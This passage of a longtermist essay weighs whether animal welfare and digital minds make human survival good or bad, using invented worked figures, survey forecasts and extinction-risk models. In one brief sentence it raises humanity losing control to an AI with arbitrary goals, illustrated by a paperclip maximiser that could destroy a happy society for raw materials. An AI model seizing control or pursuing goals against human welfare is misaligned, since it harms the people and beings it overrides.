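In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to determine whether nature contains more enjoyment or suffering, using a model of evolution. In the model, animals feel enjoyment as a reward for reproducing and suffering as a punishment for failing. Both feelings use biological resources, and natural selection makes the difference between them as large as those resources allow. Because far more animals fail than succeed, Ng concluded that there was probably more suffering than enjoyment in nature.

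Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in this model. Once they corrected it, either suffering or enjoyment could be greater. In their illustration, *n* animals fail for every one that succeeds, *M* is the average amount an animal can spend on feelings, and *α* is a constant that determines how much feeling a given expense produces. Each feeling grows more slowly as an animal spends more on it. The average suffering per animal minus the average enjoyment is then

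[(*n* − 1) ln((*αM* + 1)(*n* + 1)/2) − *n* ln *n*] / (*n* + 1).

Suppose nine animals fail for every one that succeeds. If *αM* is 1, the successful animal's enjoyment (2.3 units) is greater than the nine failures' total suffering (0.9 units). If *αM* is 3, the suffering (7.2 units) is greater than the enjoyment (3.0 units). Nobody knows the value of *αM* for any species. Groff and Ng note that suffering is more likely to be greater in species with more intense experiences. If so, the animals with the widest welfare ranges, which get the highest moral weights, would also be the most likely to have bad lives.

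The correction removes one argument for pessimism, but it does not show that enjoyment is greater, as Freitas-Groff (2019) says in *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer*, a blog post about the paper he wrote with Ng. He adds that many writers cite several sources for the claim that suffering dominates, but those sources all cite Ng's 1995 paper. The agreement among those sources is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

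An evolutionary argument also supports optimism. If a young fish can do almost nothing to avoid being eaten, intense pain will not help it survive, so natural selection should have made such pain milder. In *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, Gloor (2026) rejects this reasoning. For example, the few fish that survive may need the same pain system later, when pain can help them escape, and evolution may be unable to weaken it only in the young. Gloor concludes that we can learn little from such models about the balance of happiness and suffering in nature. He recommends either remaining uncertain or relying on more direct evidence, such as studies of the lives of representative animals.

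Few such studies exist. *Core Concepts*, by the research organisation Wild Animal Initiative, treats the question as unresolved and in need of more empirical work. Browning and Veit accept that suffering is widespread in the wild but doubt that it outweighs the good. In a comment on O'Brien's article, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that he was not convinced that wild animals' suffering makes the living world bad overall. Because there is so little evidence, a calculation that depends on the value of the average wild animal's life should be run with both a positive and a negative value.

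### If humanity stays on Earth

Wild animals matter differently if humanity never leaves Earth. Animals that can feel have existed for about half a billion years and have survived several mass extinctions. Earth should remain habitable for roughly another billion years. Most wild animals would probably outlive humanity, so their welfare is part of both V(survival) and V(extinction) and cancels out except for what people would have changed:

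value of survival = human welfare + farmed animals' welfare + (wild animals' welfare with people − their welfare without people).

Farmed animals are the simplest part, because hardly any would exist without people. This example counts 3.5 farmed land animals per person, all treated as chickens, plus 13 fish. It again assumes that humans average +0.5, and that farmed animals average −0.3. Both figures are invented.

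| Weights | People | Farmed land animals | Farmed fish | Total per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron count | +0.5 | −0.003 | −0.0005 | +0.50 |
| Square root | +0.5 | −0.05 | −0.04 | +0.40 |
| Rethink Priorities, medians | +0.5 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.20 |

With Rethink Priorities' weights, the suffering of farmed animals is enough to make the current state of the world bad overall. Whether it also makes survival bad depends on how long factory farming lasts. If factory farming ended within a century and humanity survived for a million years, factory farming would barely affect the total value of survival.

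O'Brien warns that animal farming may not end. Even with good substitutes, people might keep preferring "natural" meat, and they might find new uses for animals, such as growing organs for transplant. Browning and Veit are more hopeful about attitudes, citing bans on battery cages and sow stalls. But they note that the number of factory-farmed animals is still rising as the human population grows and intensive methods spread to new places.

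According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, people have so far affected wild animals mainly by destroying their habitats and permanently reducing their numbers. Suppose that Earth would have 100 million insects per person without us and that our presence removes 10% of them. At an average welfare of −0.1, the missing insects would have contributed −1.2 per person if weighted by neuron count, or about −1,080 if weighted by its square root. Preventing their existence is therefore worth more than the +0.5 of human welfare on either weighting. If insects average +0.1 instead, the same habitat loss removes 1.2 or 1,080 of welfare per person, and survival is bad unless people later make up for it.

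The belief that insects suffer is a reason to favor human survival if people stay on Earth and reduce insect numbers, but a reason against it if people take insects into space.

It is uncertain whether people reduce the number of wild animals. O'Brien discusses a 2020 WWF report that found an average decline of 68% since 1970 in monitored vertebrate populations. This does not mean that the total number of animals fell by that much. Invasive species may replace native ones, and many small animals may replace a few large ones. Browning and Veit add that climate change could let insects spread further north and south. If human activity increases the number of small animals, the conclusions about habitat loss are reversed.

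Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that reducing extinction risk would be good under most views that count only welfare, if humanity stays on Earth. This is clear if animals have little weight, or if wild animals' lives are bad and humans reduce the number of wild animals. It is less clear if wild animals' lives are good, because habitat loss is then a harm. They suggest that humans may eventually be able to help wild animals, which could offset some of that harm.

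Helping wild animals in the future could matter more than anything people do to animals now, because the benefits could last so long. Rowe argues that if wild animals' lives are bad, the main reason to prevent human extinction may be that people could improve those lives. O'Brien agrees and lists reducing existential risk among the ways to help animals. One technology he discusses is the gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population. In principle, people could use gene drives to spread traits that reduce suffering, and the benefits could continue even if humanity later died out.

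O'Brien estimates that farmed animals endure about 16 billion years of suffering every year, more than 800 times his low estimate for wild animals. Another century of farming at that level would add 1.6 trillion years of suffering, but ending wild animals' suffering for a billion years would prevent about 19 quadrillion years, even on the low estimate. A one-in-12,000 chance that people achieve this would be enough to offset the century of farming. If farming also lasted a billion years, however, even certain success in ending wild animals' suffering would not make up for it.

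People might not try to help wild animals, since many value wild nature as it is and would oppose large-scale intervention. Changing one species can also harm others. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) argues for a precautionary approach to these risks that still allows intervention. *Why I No Longer Prioritize Wild Animal Welfare* tentatively concludes that, over the next ten years, efforts to help wild animals look less cost-effective than efforts to help farmed animals. Neither assessment is much evidence of what a civilisation could do in ten thousand years. Ord says that his case for preventing human extinction is strongest when it rests on humans being the only known beings that can try to make the future good or just. That ability is valuable to wild animals only if people are more likely to use it to help them than to harm them.

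### If people spread wildlife beyond Earth

If wild animals' lives are bad, the most serious harm people could do to them is to multiply them on other planets. Settlers might create whole ecosystems to make a planet habitable. People could also send microbes to distant planets in the hope that complex life would evolve there, or carry them there by accident on a spacecraft. O'Brien notes that a deliberate mission would be relatively cheap and need only current or near-future technology.

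Even a tiny probability of this could outweigh everything people might do for wild animals on Earth. Suppose there is a 0.0001% chance, or one in a million, that human survival leads to Earth-like wildlife on a million planets. The expected increase is

0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 additional Earth's worth of wildlife.

If wild lives are bad, this expected harm is as large as the benefit of completely ending wild animals' suffering on Earth. People are far from certain to achieve that, so the expected harm is larger than the expected benefit. If they had a 10% chance, for example, the expected harm would be ten times as large. A million planets is also a small number for space settlement, since our supercluster of galaxies contains about 10 trillion stars.

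O'Brien makes a similar calculation for a single planet. If animals there suffered only as much as in his low estimate for Earth, and survived for a billion years, lowering the chance of creating such a world by 0.1 percentage points would prevent about 19 trillion years of suffering in expectation. That is more than all farmed animals would suffer in a thousand years at present rates.

These calculations are weak because they also work in the other direction. If people are just as likely to fill a million planets with happy animals as with miserable ones, and the happiness is as intense as the misery, the two possibilities cancel out. O'Brien himself suggests that people who learned how to give wild animals good lives could spread happy animals to other worlds. The result therefore depends on the difference between two very small probabilities, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.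 If the average wild animal already has a good life, spreading wildlife counts in favour of survival.

Some ways of spreading life would also take longer to produce animals. On Earth, about three and a half billion years passed between the first microbes and the first sentient animals. Microbes from a spacecraft might never evolve into animals, or might do so only after the planet's most habitable period had ended. Settlers who brought fish and insects could create an ecosystem with animals much sooner.

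It is possible to reduce some of this risk without giving up on human survival. O'Brien proposes legal limits on sending non-human life to other worlds and strict rules for decontaminating spacecraft, alongside work to reduce existential risk. Survival would be less risky for animals if these limits were likely to hold. But they would have to bind settlers for a very long time, and O'Brien expects distant colonies to develop their own values.

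## Whether digital minds would outweigh humans and animals

In the earlier worked example, digital minds dominated the value of survival because the invented numbers made them so numerous. The argument that real digital minds would also outweigh all humans and animals combined has five premises:

1. A mind that runs on a computer can have moral status.
2. If humanity survives, somebody will make such minds.
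3. A given amount of energy and matter can support far more of them than it can support humans or animals.
4. Each one may count for as much as a human, or for more.
5. Civilisation will last long enough for their numbers to become enormous.

If all five are true, humans and animals contribute almost nothing to the total. Digital minds would dominate just as much if their lives were terrible as if they were wonderful, because the argument is only about the size of their contribution.

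### Whether a computer could have experiences

The main argument that computers could be sentient is that experience seems to depend on how a system is organised, and computers can be organised in a very wide range of ways. What people experience varies systematically with how their brains process information. *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, a blog post, points out that nobody knows of any similar variation with biological details that don't affect how the brain works. A large shift in neurotransmitter levels changes experience, but it also changes what the brain does. Meanwhile, the activity of individual cells varies all the time and experience stays fairly steady.

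In a living brain, however, the organisation always occurs in living tissue. Nobody has yet found the same organisation in another material and confirmed that it feels anything, so the evidence is consistent with the view that living tissue is also necessary for feeling.

*Why digital minds could be a big deal* replies that it would be a remarkable coincidence if consciousness required one particular biological feature, since evolution could easily have missed it. This reply is weaker than it looks, because only conscious beings can ask what consciousness requires, and they would find that evolution had produced the feature however unlikely that was.

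The post gives a probability of about 70% that an AI system could be a moral patient. Part of this comes from the possibility, discussed earlier, of moral status without consciousness. According to the post, this idea deserves some weight but is doubtful, because philosophers developed their theories of welfare with conscious beings in mind and may have taken experience for granted.

### Whether anyone will make them

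The most detailed forecasts come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The sample included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human.

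| Digital minds are or will be | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Possible in principle | 90% |
| Created at some point | 73% |
| Created by 2030 | 20% |
| Created by 2040 | 40% |
| Created by 2050 | 50% |
| Created by 2100 | 65% |

These figures are probably higher than a broader group of experts would give, because people who find digital minds plausible or important are more likely to study them and to answer surveys about them. The differences between the groups fit this explanation. The median estimate of the chance that digital minds will be created by 2040 was about 50% among digital minds researchers and AI specialists, 35% among other academics, and 15% among forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters.

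The survey's figures are also too low for this purpose. Many participants lowered their estimates because a catastrophe, such as human extinction, might happen before anyone made a digital mind. The value of survival depends on the probability that people will make digital minds if humanity survives, which must be higher.

Participants expected demand for digital companions and for copies of human minds, and some thought digital minds would appear as a by-product of building more capable AI. Others thought regulators might intervene, or people might choose not to create beings they would have obligations to. AI systems also may not need experiences to do useful work. If the AI systems of early 2025 had none, as several participants assumed, AI can be very capable without being conscious.

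### How many there could be

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, forecasts the number of digital minds without trying to settle which systems are sentient. He counts AI systems that show enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the capacity to learn and change, and general intelligence. One of his methods estimates demand for products such as virtual friends, assistants and robots. The other projects the supply of AI chips and assumes digital minds use a small share of them. He concludes there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% interval covering several orders of magnitude.

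Caviola and Saad's participants expected much faster growth. For this question, they had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system and would arrive by 2040. They then estimated how long it would take for digital minds' total welfare capacity to match that of a given number of humans.

| Combined welfare capacity | Median | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 13 years |
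| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 498 years |

Going from 1,000 to a trillion in nine years requires growing about tenfold a year. Some participants found this realistic because the computing power used to train AI was growing 4.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, or about 14-fold together. The mean estimates are much longer because a few participants expected growth to take centuries. The assumption about 2040 also favours fast growth, because digital minds are presumably easy to make if one arrives that soon as an ordinary AI system.

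The two forecasts measure different things, and they also differ on what limits the number of digital minds. Shiller assumes that companies will build digital minds to serve people, so the number of virtual friends, for example, depends on how many people want one. He does not expect computing power to be the main limit. Digital minds could far outnumber humans only if there were some other reason to run them. Shiller's examples are AI workers and the inhabitants of large simulations. His median forecast includes few such minds, but they make up most of the expected number because some unlikely scenarios contain so many of them. Other possible reasons are that digital minds want to copy themselves, or that people create happy minds for the minds' own sake.

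The numbers used in the dominance argument are far larger still, because they come from asking how many minds physics would allow. In his 2003 article, Bostrom assumed that each of the 10^13 (10 trillion) stars in our supercluster could sustain 10^10 biological humans. That makes 10^23 people at a time. If a civilisation used the energy of each star for computing instead, it could carry out about 10^42 operations per second per star. Bostrom took a human brain to need about 10^17, so each star could run

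10^42 / 10^17 = 10^25 human-like minds,

and the supercluster could run 10^38. This is 10^15 times the number of biological humans. The difference is so large because biological people need habitable planets, and a planet catches very little of its star's light. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's.

In 2013 Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could support 10^34 years of biological human life over its whole future, or 10^54 years of digital life, which is 10^20 times as much. He presented both numbers as lower bounds on what an advanced civilisation could achieve. They are closer to upper bounds as forecasts, because a civilisation would have to fill almost everything accessible to it with minds to reach them.

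Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises longtermists for confusing how many people a region could support with how many will live there. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries. In one projection he cites, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if this continues worldwide. He adds that digital populations may come closer to the number a region could support, because their designers could program them to value expansion. If so, low human birth rates would make digital minds a larger share of the future population.

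The physical estimates show only that there is room for so many digital minds. Whether anyone would want that many remains uncertain. Birnbaum (2026), in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, calls the case for vast numbers intuitive on the surface but underdeveloped.

### How much each mind could count

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. They describe nine ways digital minds could be super-beneficiaries. These affect different parts of the earlier formula, life-years × moral weight × average welfare level.

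Digital minds could accumulate many life-years because they could be copied quickly, sustained with few resources and run at high speed. Software takes moments to copy, so a population of digital minds could grow in a few years by as much as a human population grows in centuries. Digital minds would also need no food, housing or medicine. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many life-years. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

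These advantages partly overlap. Running a mind twice as fast takes about twice as much hardware, at least up to very high speeds, and the same hardware could instead run a second mind at normal speed. Someone who has already counted the extra minds cannot multiply the total again for speed. Similarly, if companies keep deleting old minds and replacing them with newer versions, this increases the number of lives but not life-years.

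Digital minds could also have a higher average welfare level. Human pleasures fade through boredom and habit, and designers could remove those limits from digital minds. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, designers could give digital minds wants that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers would not count satisfying such a wish toward welfare, because the wish is unreasonable or because nothing in the mind's emotional life depends on it. But designers could also give a digital mind ordinary wishes for friendship, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them in a virtual world using few resources.

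Other changes would widen the welfare range. A digital mind might feel pleasure or pain more intense than any human brain can produce. It might also have stronger preferences than any human, although it is unclear what this would mean, because the usual theory measures the strength of a preference only against the same being's other preferences and so provides no common scale for comparing two beings. One solution is to give everyone's preferences equal influence overall, but then a digital thermostat could count for as much as a person. On theories that include goods such as knowledge or friendship, a digital mind could have more of those goods than any human life could contain.

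The last possibility on Shulman and Bostrom's list is to change the size of the mind. If a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the computing power it needs, many tiny minds produce the most welfare from a fixed amount of computing power. If welfare grows faster, a few giant minds are best. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a somewhat unlikely coincidence if welfare per unit of computing power peaked at human size.

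Apart from super-beneficiaries, there could be "super-patients", beings with a higher moral status than humans and therefore a status multiplier above 1. Kagan's view allows this, because a machine could have the relevant mental abilities to a greater degree than any human. Others believe that humans already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that at least one of the nine ways will probably work, since each popular theory of welfare allows several of them. Most participants in Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times the human welfare capacity would contribute much in the first ten years. The dominance argument does not depend on such minds, because even if each digital mind had only a thousandth of a human's weight, Bostrom's ratio of 10^20 would leave 10^17 times as much weighted life.

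### Counting minds that share a model

The number of digital minds is not always clear. Suppose one AI model runs on one group of chips and acts as a friend to 100 people, who each talk to it for six hours a week. Shiller would count 100 digital minds, because he counts the individuals that users seem to meet. Counting by hardware would give one. Counting by conversation time would give 600 hours a week, equivalent to about 3.6 minds talking nonstop.

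For the total view, running time is the most useful of these measures, because the view adds up welfare over time regardless of whose it is. But it does matter whether two copies in identical states have twice as much experience as one. If they do not, a million identical copies of a blissful moment may be worth no more than one. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. The problem is smaller for copies with different users, because their conversations soon give them different experiences.

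One participant in Caviola and Saad's survey suspected that a large amount of welfare capacity might already exist, spread in small amounts across the many conversations of current language models. This kind of uncertainty could change a near-term estimate by a factor of 100 or more, but it matters much less to an argument based on a factor of 10^20.

### The threshold

Let *R* be the amount of weighted digital life, compared with weighted biological life, in a future where all five premises are true. Let *J* be their joint probability, meaning the chance that all of them are true together. For every unit of biological life, the expected amount of digital life is then *J* × *R*. If digital and biological lives are about equally far from neutral on average, digital minds dominate when

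*J* > 1 / *R*.

With *R* = 10^20, the threshold is 10^-20, or one in a hundred billion billion. Someone who gave each of the five premises a probability of one in 10,000, assuming the premises before it were true, would be exactly at the threshold, because 0.0001^5 = 10^-20.

With less extreme doubts, the result is far above the threshold. Suppose there is a 50% chance that digital minds can have moral status, a 50% chance that people will make them, a 10% chance that there will be as many as the physical estimates allow, a 10% chance that each will count for about as much as a human, and a 1% chance that civilisation will last long enough. The joint probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000025, and the expected ratio of digital to biological life is 2.5 × 10^15.

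The threshold changes if the welfare levels differ. It rises to 10^-17 if expected digital welfare is only a thousandth as far from neutral as biological welfare, which could happen if good and bad possibilities for digital minds partly cancel.

Digital minds could also dominate in expectation without the largest estimates. A 1% chance of a future with a million times as much digital as biological life is enough to make the expected ratio 10,000.

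### If the risk of extinction persists

The physical estimates assume that civilisation lasts for billions of years. Thorstad objects that the risk of extinction recurs every century. If the risk is *r* in every century, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 99 for a risk of 1% and 4 for a risk of 20%. He applies this to an estimate that people could fill the Milky Way with 10^25 lives per century for 10^11 centuries, or 10^36 lives in total. The expected number of lives falls to about 10^27 if the risk is 1% per century, and to 4 × 10^25 if it is 20%.

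Very long futures therefore require extremely low risk. The average risk per century would have to be below about two in a million for even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15 to 20%. They can still expect a very long future if they believe that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will drop and stay low. If the risk stays high, preventing any single catastrophe is less valuable, because another one will probably follow.

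Persistent risk shortens the biological future as well, so it does not necessarily change the ratio between digital and biological life. Suppose that digital minds appear after *m* centuries and from then on there is *K* times as much digital as biological life. The expected ratio is

*J* × *K* × (1 − *r*)^*m*.

If the risk is 20% per century and the delay is five centuries, the last factor is 0.33, so the delay reduces the ratio by only two thirds.

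The effect is much larger if the digital population grows slowly, because a short future then ends before the largest populations exist. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, works out the expected value of the future for several patterns of growth. One of them is growth with the cube of time, which is what would happen if settlers spread in all directions at a constant speed. The expected total is then

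(1 − *r*)(1 + 4(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)²) / *r*⁴.

The next table applies this formula to digital minds, on the assumption that they contribute 1 unit in the first century, 8 in the second, 27 in the third and so on, while biological life stays on Earth and contributes 1 unit every century.

| Risk per century | Expected biological life | Expected digital life | Digital minds dominate if *J* is above |
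|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 2,420 | 1 in 605 |
| 1% | 99 | 588 million | 1 in 5.9 million |
| 0.1% | 999 | 6 trillion | 1 in 6 billion |

At a risk of 20%, the threshold is no longer extremely low. Someone who gives sentient computers a 1% chance and the rest of the argument a 10% chance has a joint probability of one in 1,000, which is too low to expect digital minds to dominate. Persistent risk is therefore a serious objection if digital minds become numerous only through slow expansion, but a weak one if they multiply on Earth within decades.

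Slower settlement makes the objection stronger. Thorstad takes a model by Christian Tarsney in which settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and adds a thousand-year pause at each planet while they fill it. In the original model, reducing extinction risk is a better use of money than improving health today if the risk is below about 1.3% per century. With the pauses, the risk must be below about 0.15%. Digital settlers might not need such long pauses, since they can copy themselves as fast as they can build computers.

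Muñoz Morán also shows that the expected value of the future is finite in all the cases he studies, provided the risk does not fall towards zero. But it can still differ enormously between cases. Suppose the risk is high now and low later, and someone reduces it by a ten-thousandth of its level for five years. The reduction is worth 0.009 years of the present world if each year of survival has the same value, and about 55,000 years if value grows with the cube of time. Adding a second dangerous period later lowers these figures by only about a fifth.

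### Other reasons for doubt

Scepticism about machine consciousness defeats the argument only if it is close to certainty. Someone who is 99.9999% sure that no computer can feel anything still accepts a one-in-a-million chance that one can. Multiplying that chance by 10^20 gives an expected value 10^14 times the biological total, before accounting for doubts about the other premises. Much greater confidence seems hard to justify without an accepted theory of consciousness.

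Anyone who accepts probabilities close to the survey's medians thinks there is an ordinary chance that digital minds will exist, not a tiny one. A sceptic might object that no one should base decisions on tiny probabilities, and some decision rules do limit their influence. But this objection applies only to people who think the argument is almost certainly wrong, or to the part of the total that comes from the most extreme futures.

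Those extreme futures would lose their influence if probability fell faster than population rose, so that a future with ten times as many minds was less than a tenth as likely. One of Caviola and Saad's participants reasoned somewhat like this, giving populations in the billions or trillions a lower probability because they sound crazy. But once a civilisation can run a trillion minds, running ten trillion mostly takes more computers and energy. A steep fall in probability at each step would need a further explanation, such as limited demand or a ban.

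Mogensen acknowledges that digital minds might outweigh humans and animals, but he bases his analysis on animals. Digital minds might be so alien that it is very difficult to predict what they would be like, and "easy to get lost in conceptual fog". Animals have varied minds that already exist and we understand reasonably well. By asking how their lives can be good or bad, he hopes to learn how different kinds of minds should affect the value of survival. He also notes that animals have always made up the vast majority of moral patients, and that one might reasonably expect this to continue.

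The appeal to history is weak evidence because nobody could make digital minds in the past. The point about understanding is a good reason to develop theories of welfare using animals first, but it does not reduce the expected contribution of digital minds. Mogensen says he takes no stand on that question.

### What dominance does to animal weights

If *R* compares digital life with human life alone, including animals raises the threshold. Suppose people settle space and take 10 billion insects per person, the top of the estimated range for today's ratio of insects to people. The table starts from Bostrom's ratio of 10^20 between digital and human life and shows how much the choice of moral weight matters.

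| Insect's weight | Weighted insect life per person, in human lives | Digital minds dominate if *J* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000012 (neuron count) | 12,000 | 1.2 × 10^-16 |
| 0.0011 (square root) | 11 million | 1.1 × 10^-13 |
| 0.073 (Fischer's book) | 730 million | 7.3 × 10^-12 |

The weights differ by a factor of about 60,000, and so do the thresholds. But even the highest threshold is less than one in 100 billion. Two people who disagree completely about insects could therefore agree on whether survival is good, if they agree about digital minds.

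Some arguments for giving insects more weight also give digital minds more weight. Under the square-root rule, dividing one large brain into many small ones raises the combined welfare range. If the rule also holds for computers, with processing power in place of neurons, running 10,000 small minds on the hardware of one human-sized mind would multiply the total range by 100. Shulman and Bostrom draw the same conclusion about any view on which welfare grows more slowly than cost. Insects might already outweigh humans on such a view, but huge populations of very simple digital minds would outweigh both.

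Animal weights matter much more if humanity never leaves Earth. An earlier example assumed 100 million insects per person without us, and that people remove 10% of them. For 8 billion people, the removed insects weigh as much as 96 billion humans by neuron count, or about 86 trillion by the square root of neuron count. A trillion human-like digital minds, the level that the median survey participant expected within ten years of the first digital mind, would outweigh the change in insects by neuron count but not by its square root. This comparison again assumes that the average digital mind's life and the average insect's life are equally far from neutral.

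The weights matter in the near term for the same reason. Birnbaum cites a Rethink Priorities projection of between 1.8 and 17.3 trillion farmed insects by 2033. If farmers raise 1.8 trillion that year and each lives for two weeks, about 69 billion are alive at any time. These insects count the same as 5 billion humans using the average weight from Fischer's book, but only 83,000 using neuron counts. If there are also 300 million digital minds, each active for six hours a week and with a 10% chance of being sentient with a human welfare range, together they count the same as about 1.1 million humans. Farmed insects then outweigh digital minds by a factor of nearly 5,000 using Fischer's average weight, but digital minds outweigh farmed insects by a factor of 13 using neuron counts.

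Even if digital minds dominate the future, caring for humans and animals may require only a tiny share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to super-beneficiaries with giving them 99.99% and leaving 0.01% for humans. On the total view, the second policy is about 99.99% as good as the first. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because the digital economy would be so rich. A similar share could protect animals. High moral weights for animals would still affect how people should treat them, even if those weights no longer determined whether survival was good.

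Animal weights could again decide that question if the expected welfare of digital minds were almost exactly neutral. Suppose the joint probability is one in a million, so that there are 10^14 units of expected digital life for each unit of human life. With 10 billion insects per person, a weight of 0.073 and an average welfare of −0.1, insects contribute −73 million. The contribution of digital minds would be smaller in magnitude only if their expected average welfare were between −0.00000073 and +0.00000073, on a scale from −1 to +1.

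## Whether digital minds would have good or bad lives

If digital minds dominate the total, whether survival is good or bad depends on whether their expected average welfare is positive or negative. Nobody can check how such minds would feel, so any forecast has to rest on who would make them and why.

Powerful digital agents would control their own circumstances and influence the rest of the world, as human adults do today. Sentient tools are conscious beings that others make or keep because they are useful. Farmed animals are one example, and digital examples might include office workers, robots and simulated people in experiments or games. Value-optimised minds would exist for the sake of their own welfare, designed to have as much of it as possible per unit of resources. The same technology could also produce minds designed to suffer as much as possible.

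Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect powerful agents to have good lives, because they will have advanced technology for getting what they want. Such agents could harm one another, but cooperation usually benefits everyone involved, and a civilisation that survived long enough to settle space would probably be good at cooperating. Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey said that digital minds might be able to remove their own unpleasant states. These reasons for optimism are strong if welfare consists in getting what one wants, but weaker if only feelings matter, because an agent that cares only about expanding its territory has no reason to devote resources to enjoying it.

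Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that, if tools can be sentient, powerless beings will outnumber powerful agents many times over. Most of the total value would then depend on how the powerful agents treat everyone else.

### The argument from future preferences

Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare what future agents will want for the world, apart from any effect on themselves, with what we would want after ideal reflection, if we had far more time, knowledge and intelligence. The two sets of preferences could be parallel, so that future agents want the same things; unrelated, so that they care about things we consider neutral; or opposed, so that they value exactly what we think is bad.

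Future agents' preferences are fairly likely to be parallel to ours if those agents care about moral reflection, since they will have better conditions for it than we do. Unrelated preferences are also likely, because values may drift at random or humanity may lose control to an AI with arbitrary goals. Opposed preferences are much less likely, because very few of all possible goals are the reverse of ours. The usual example of unrelated goals is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It might destroy a happy society for the raw materials, but it would not aim to make anyone miserable.

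Some people want others to suffer, out of sadism, hatred or revenge. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such wishes are a small part of what people want for others. They argue that most people would prefer everyone to be happy if they had to give up nothing for it, that societies have rules against hurting people but none against helping them, and that most of the suffering people cause today comes from indifference or laziness. They admit this is hard to quantify.

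A sentient tool is designed to do a job, so its welfare is a side effect. Value-optimised minds could produce far more welfare from the same resources. In humans, the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of that supports conscious experience, and only a fraction of that experience is intense. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that minds designed for intense experience might be more efficient by orders of magnitude. If so, devoting a small share of resources to value-optimised minds could outweigh a great deal of incidental suffering among sentient tools.

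Suppose a civilisation has 1,000 units of resources. It spends 990 on sentient tools, 9 on minds optimised for happiness and 1 on minds optimised for suffering. Each unit of resources produces an average welfare of −0.1 when spent on tools, +100 when spent on happy minds and −100 when spent on suffering minds. The table shows the resulting welfare and how it differs when one assumption changes. All the numbers are invented.

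| Assumption | Sentient tools | Minds made to be happy | Minds made to suffer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | −99 | +900 | −100 | +701 |
| Tools average +0.1 | +99 | +900 | −100 | +899 |
| Tools average −1 | −990 | +900 | −100 | −190 |
| Optimised minds produce only 10 per unit | −99 | +90 | −10 | −19 |
| Nobody makes optimised minds | −99 | 0 | 0 | −99 |

The expected value of the future can be positive even if most futures are bad. Agents in the better futures deliberately spend resources on welfare, while agents in the worse ones are selfish or pursue unrelated goals, so they affect the welfare of others only as a side effect and the total stays closer to zero. If a good future is worth +701 and a bad one −99, a one-in-eight chance of the good future is enough to make the expected value positive.

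Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that space settlement has positive expected value on most views that count only welfare, though the majority is not overwhelming. They think its expected value would be negative only on views that give strong priority to preventing suffering.

One weak point is the expectation that reflection will bring values together. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* accepts that people with very different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement supports only limited convergence. People who all want wealth may use it very differently, and a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy would have a lot left over after making everyone healthy.

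People can also do enormous harm while pursuing unrelated goals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves cite war, slavery and factory farming as examples, and add that economic and political systems often produce results that few individuals want. The argument therefore depends on how large future side effects will be relative to the amount of deliberate benevolence, and nobody can make that comparison with confidence.

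### Whether benevolent agents would keep their influence

Agents who spend resources making others happy might lose out to agents who spend everything on growth. If so, few value-optimised minds would exist, and the total value would depend on how well sentient tools lived. Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer this worry with arguments from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and from Carl Shulman.

Christiano argues that natural selection favours patience over selfishness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons to survive and gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. Human evolution did not work this way because animals rarely plan for distant consequences and cannot reliably pass on their values to their offspring, but digital agents might be able to do both. In the long run, most influence would go to those who care most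 about the distant future, and people's wishes for the distant future tend to be more altruistic than their everyday wishes. He also thinks altruists would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources.

Shulman similarly argues that altruistic space settlers can expand almost as fast as settlers who care only about expansion, because they can put off creating happy minds until they have secured their territory.

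However, patient people are not necessarily kind. A religious fanatic may also plan for the next thousand years, and so may a dictator who expects to live that long. If altruists start with ten times as much influence as fanatics, but the fanatics' influence grows 10% faster in each generation, the fanatics overtake them after 25 generations. Christiano's argument explains why short-sighted groups would lose influence, but not which far-sighted group would win.

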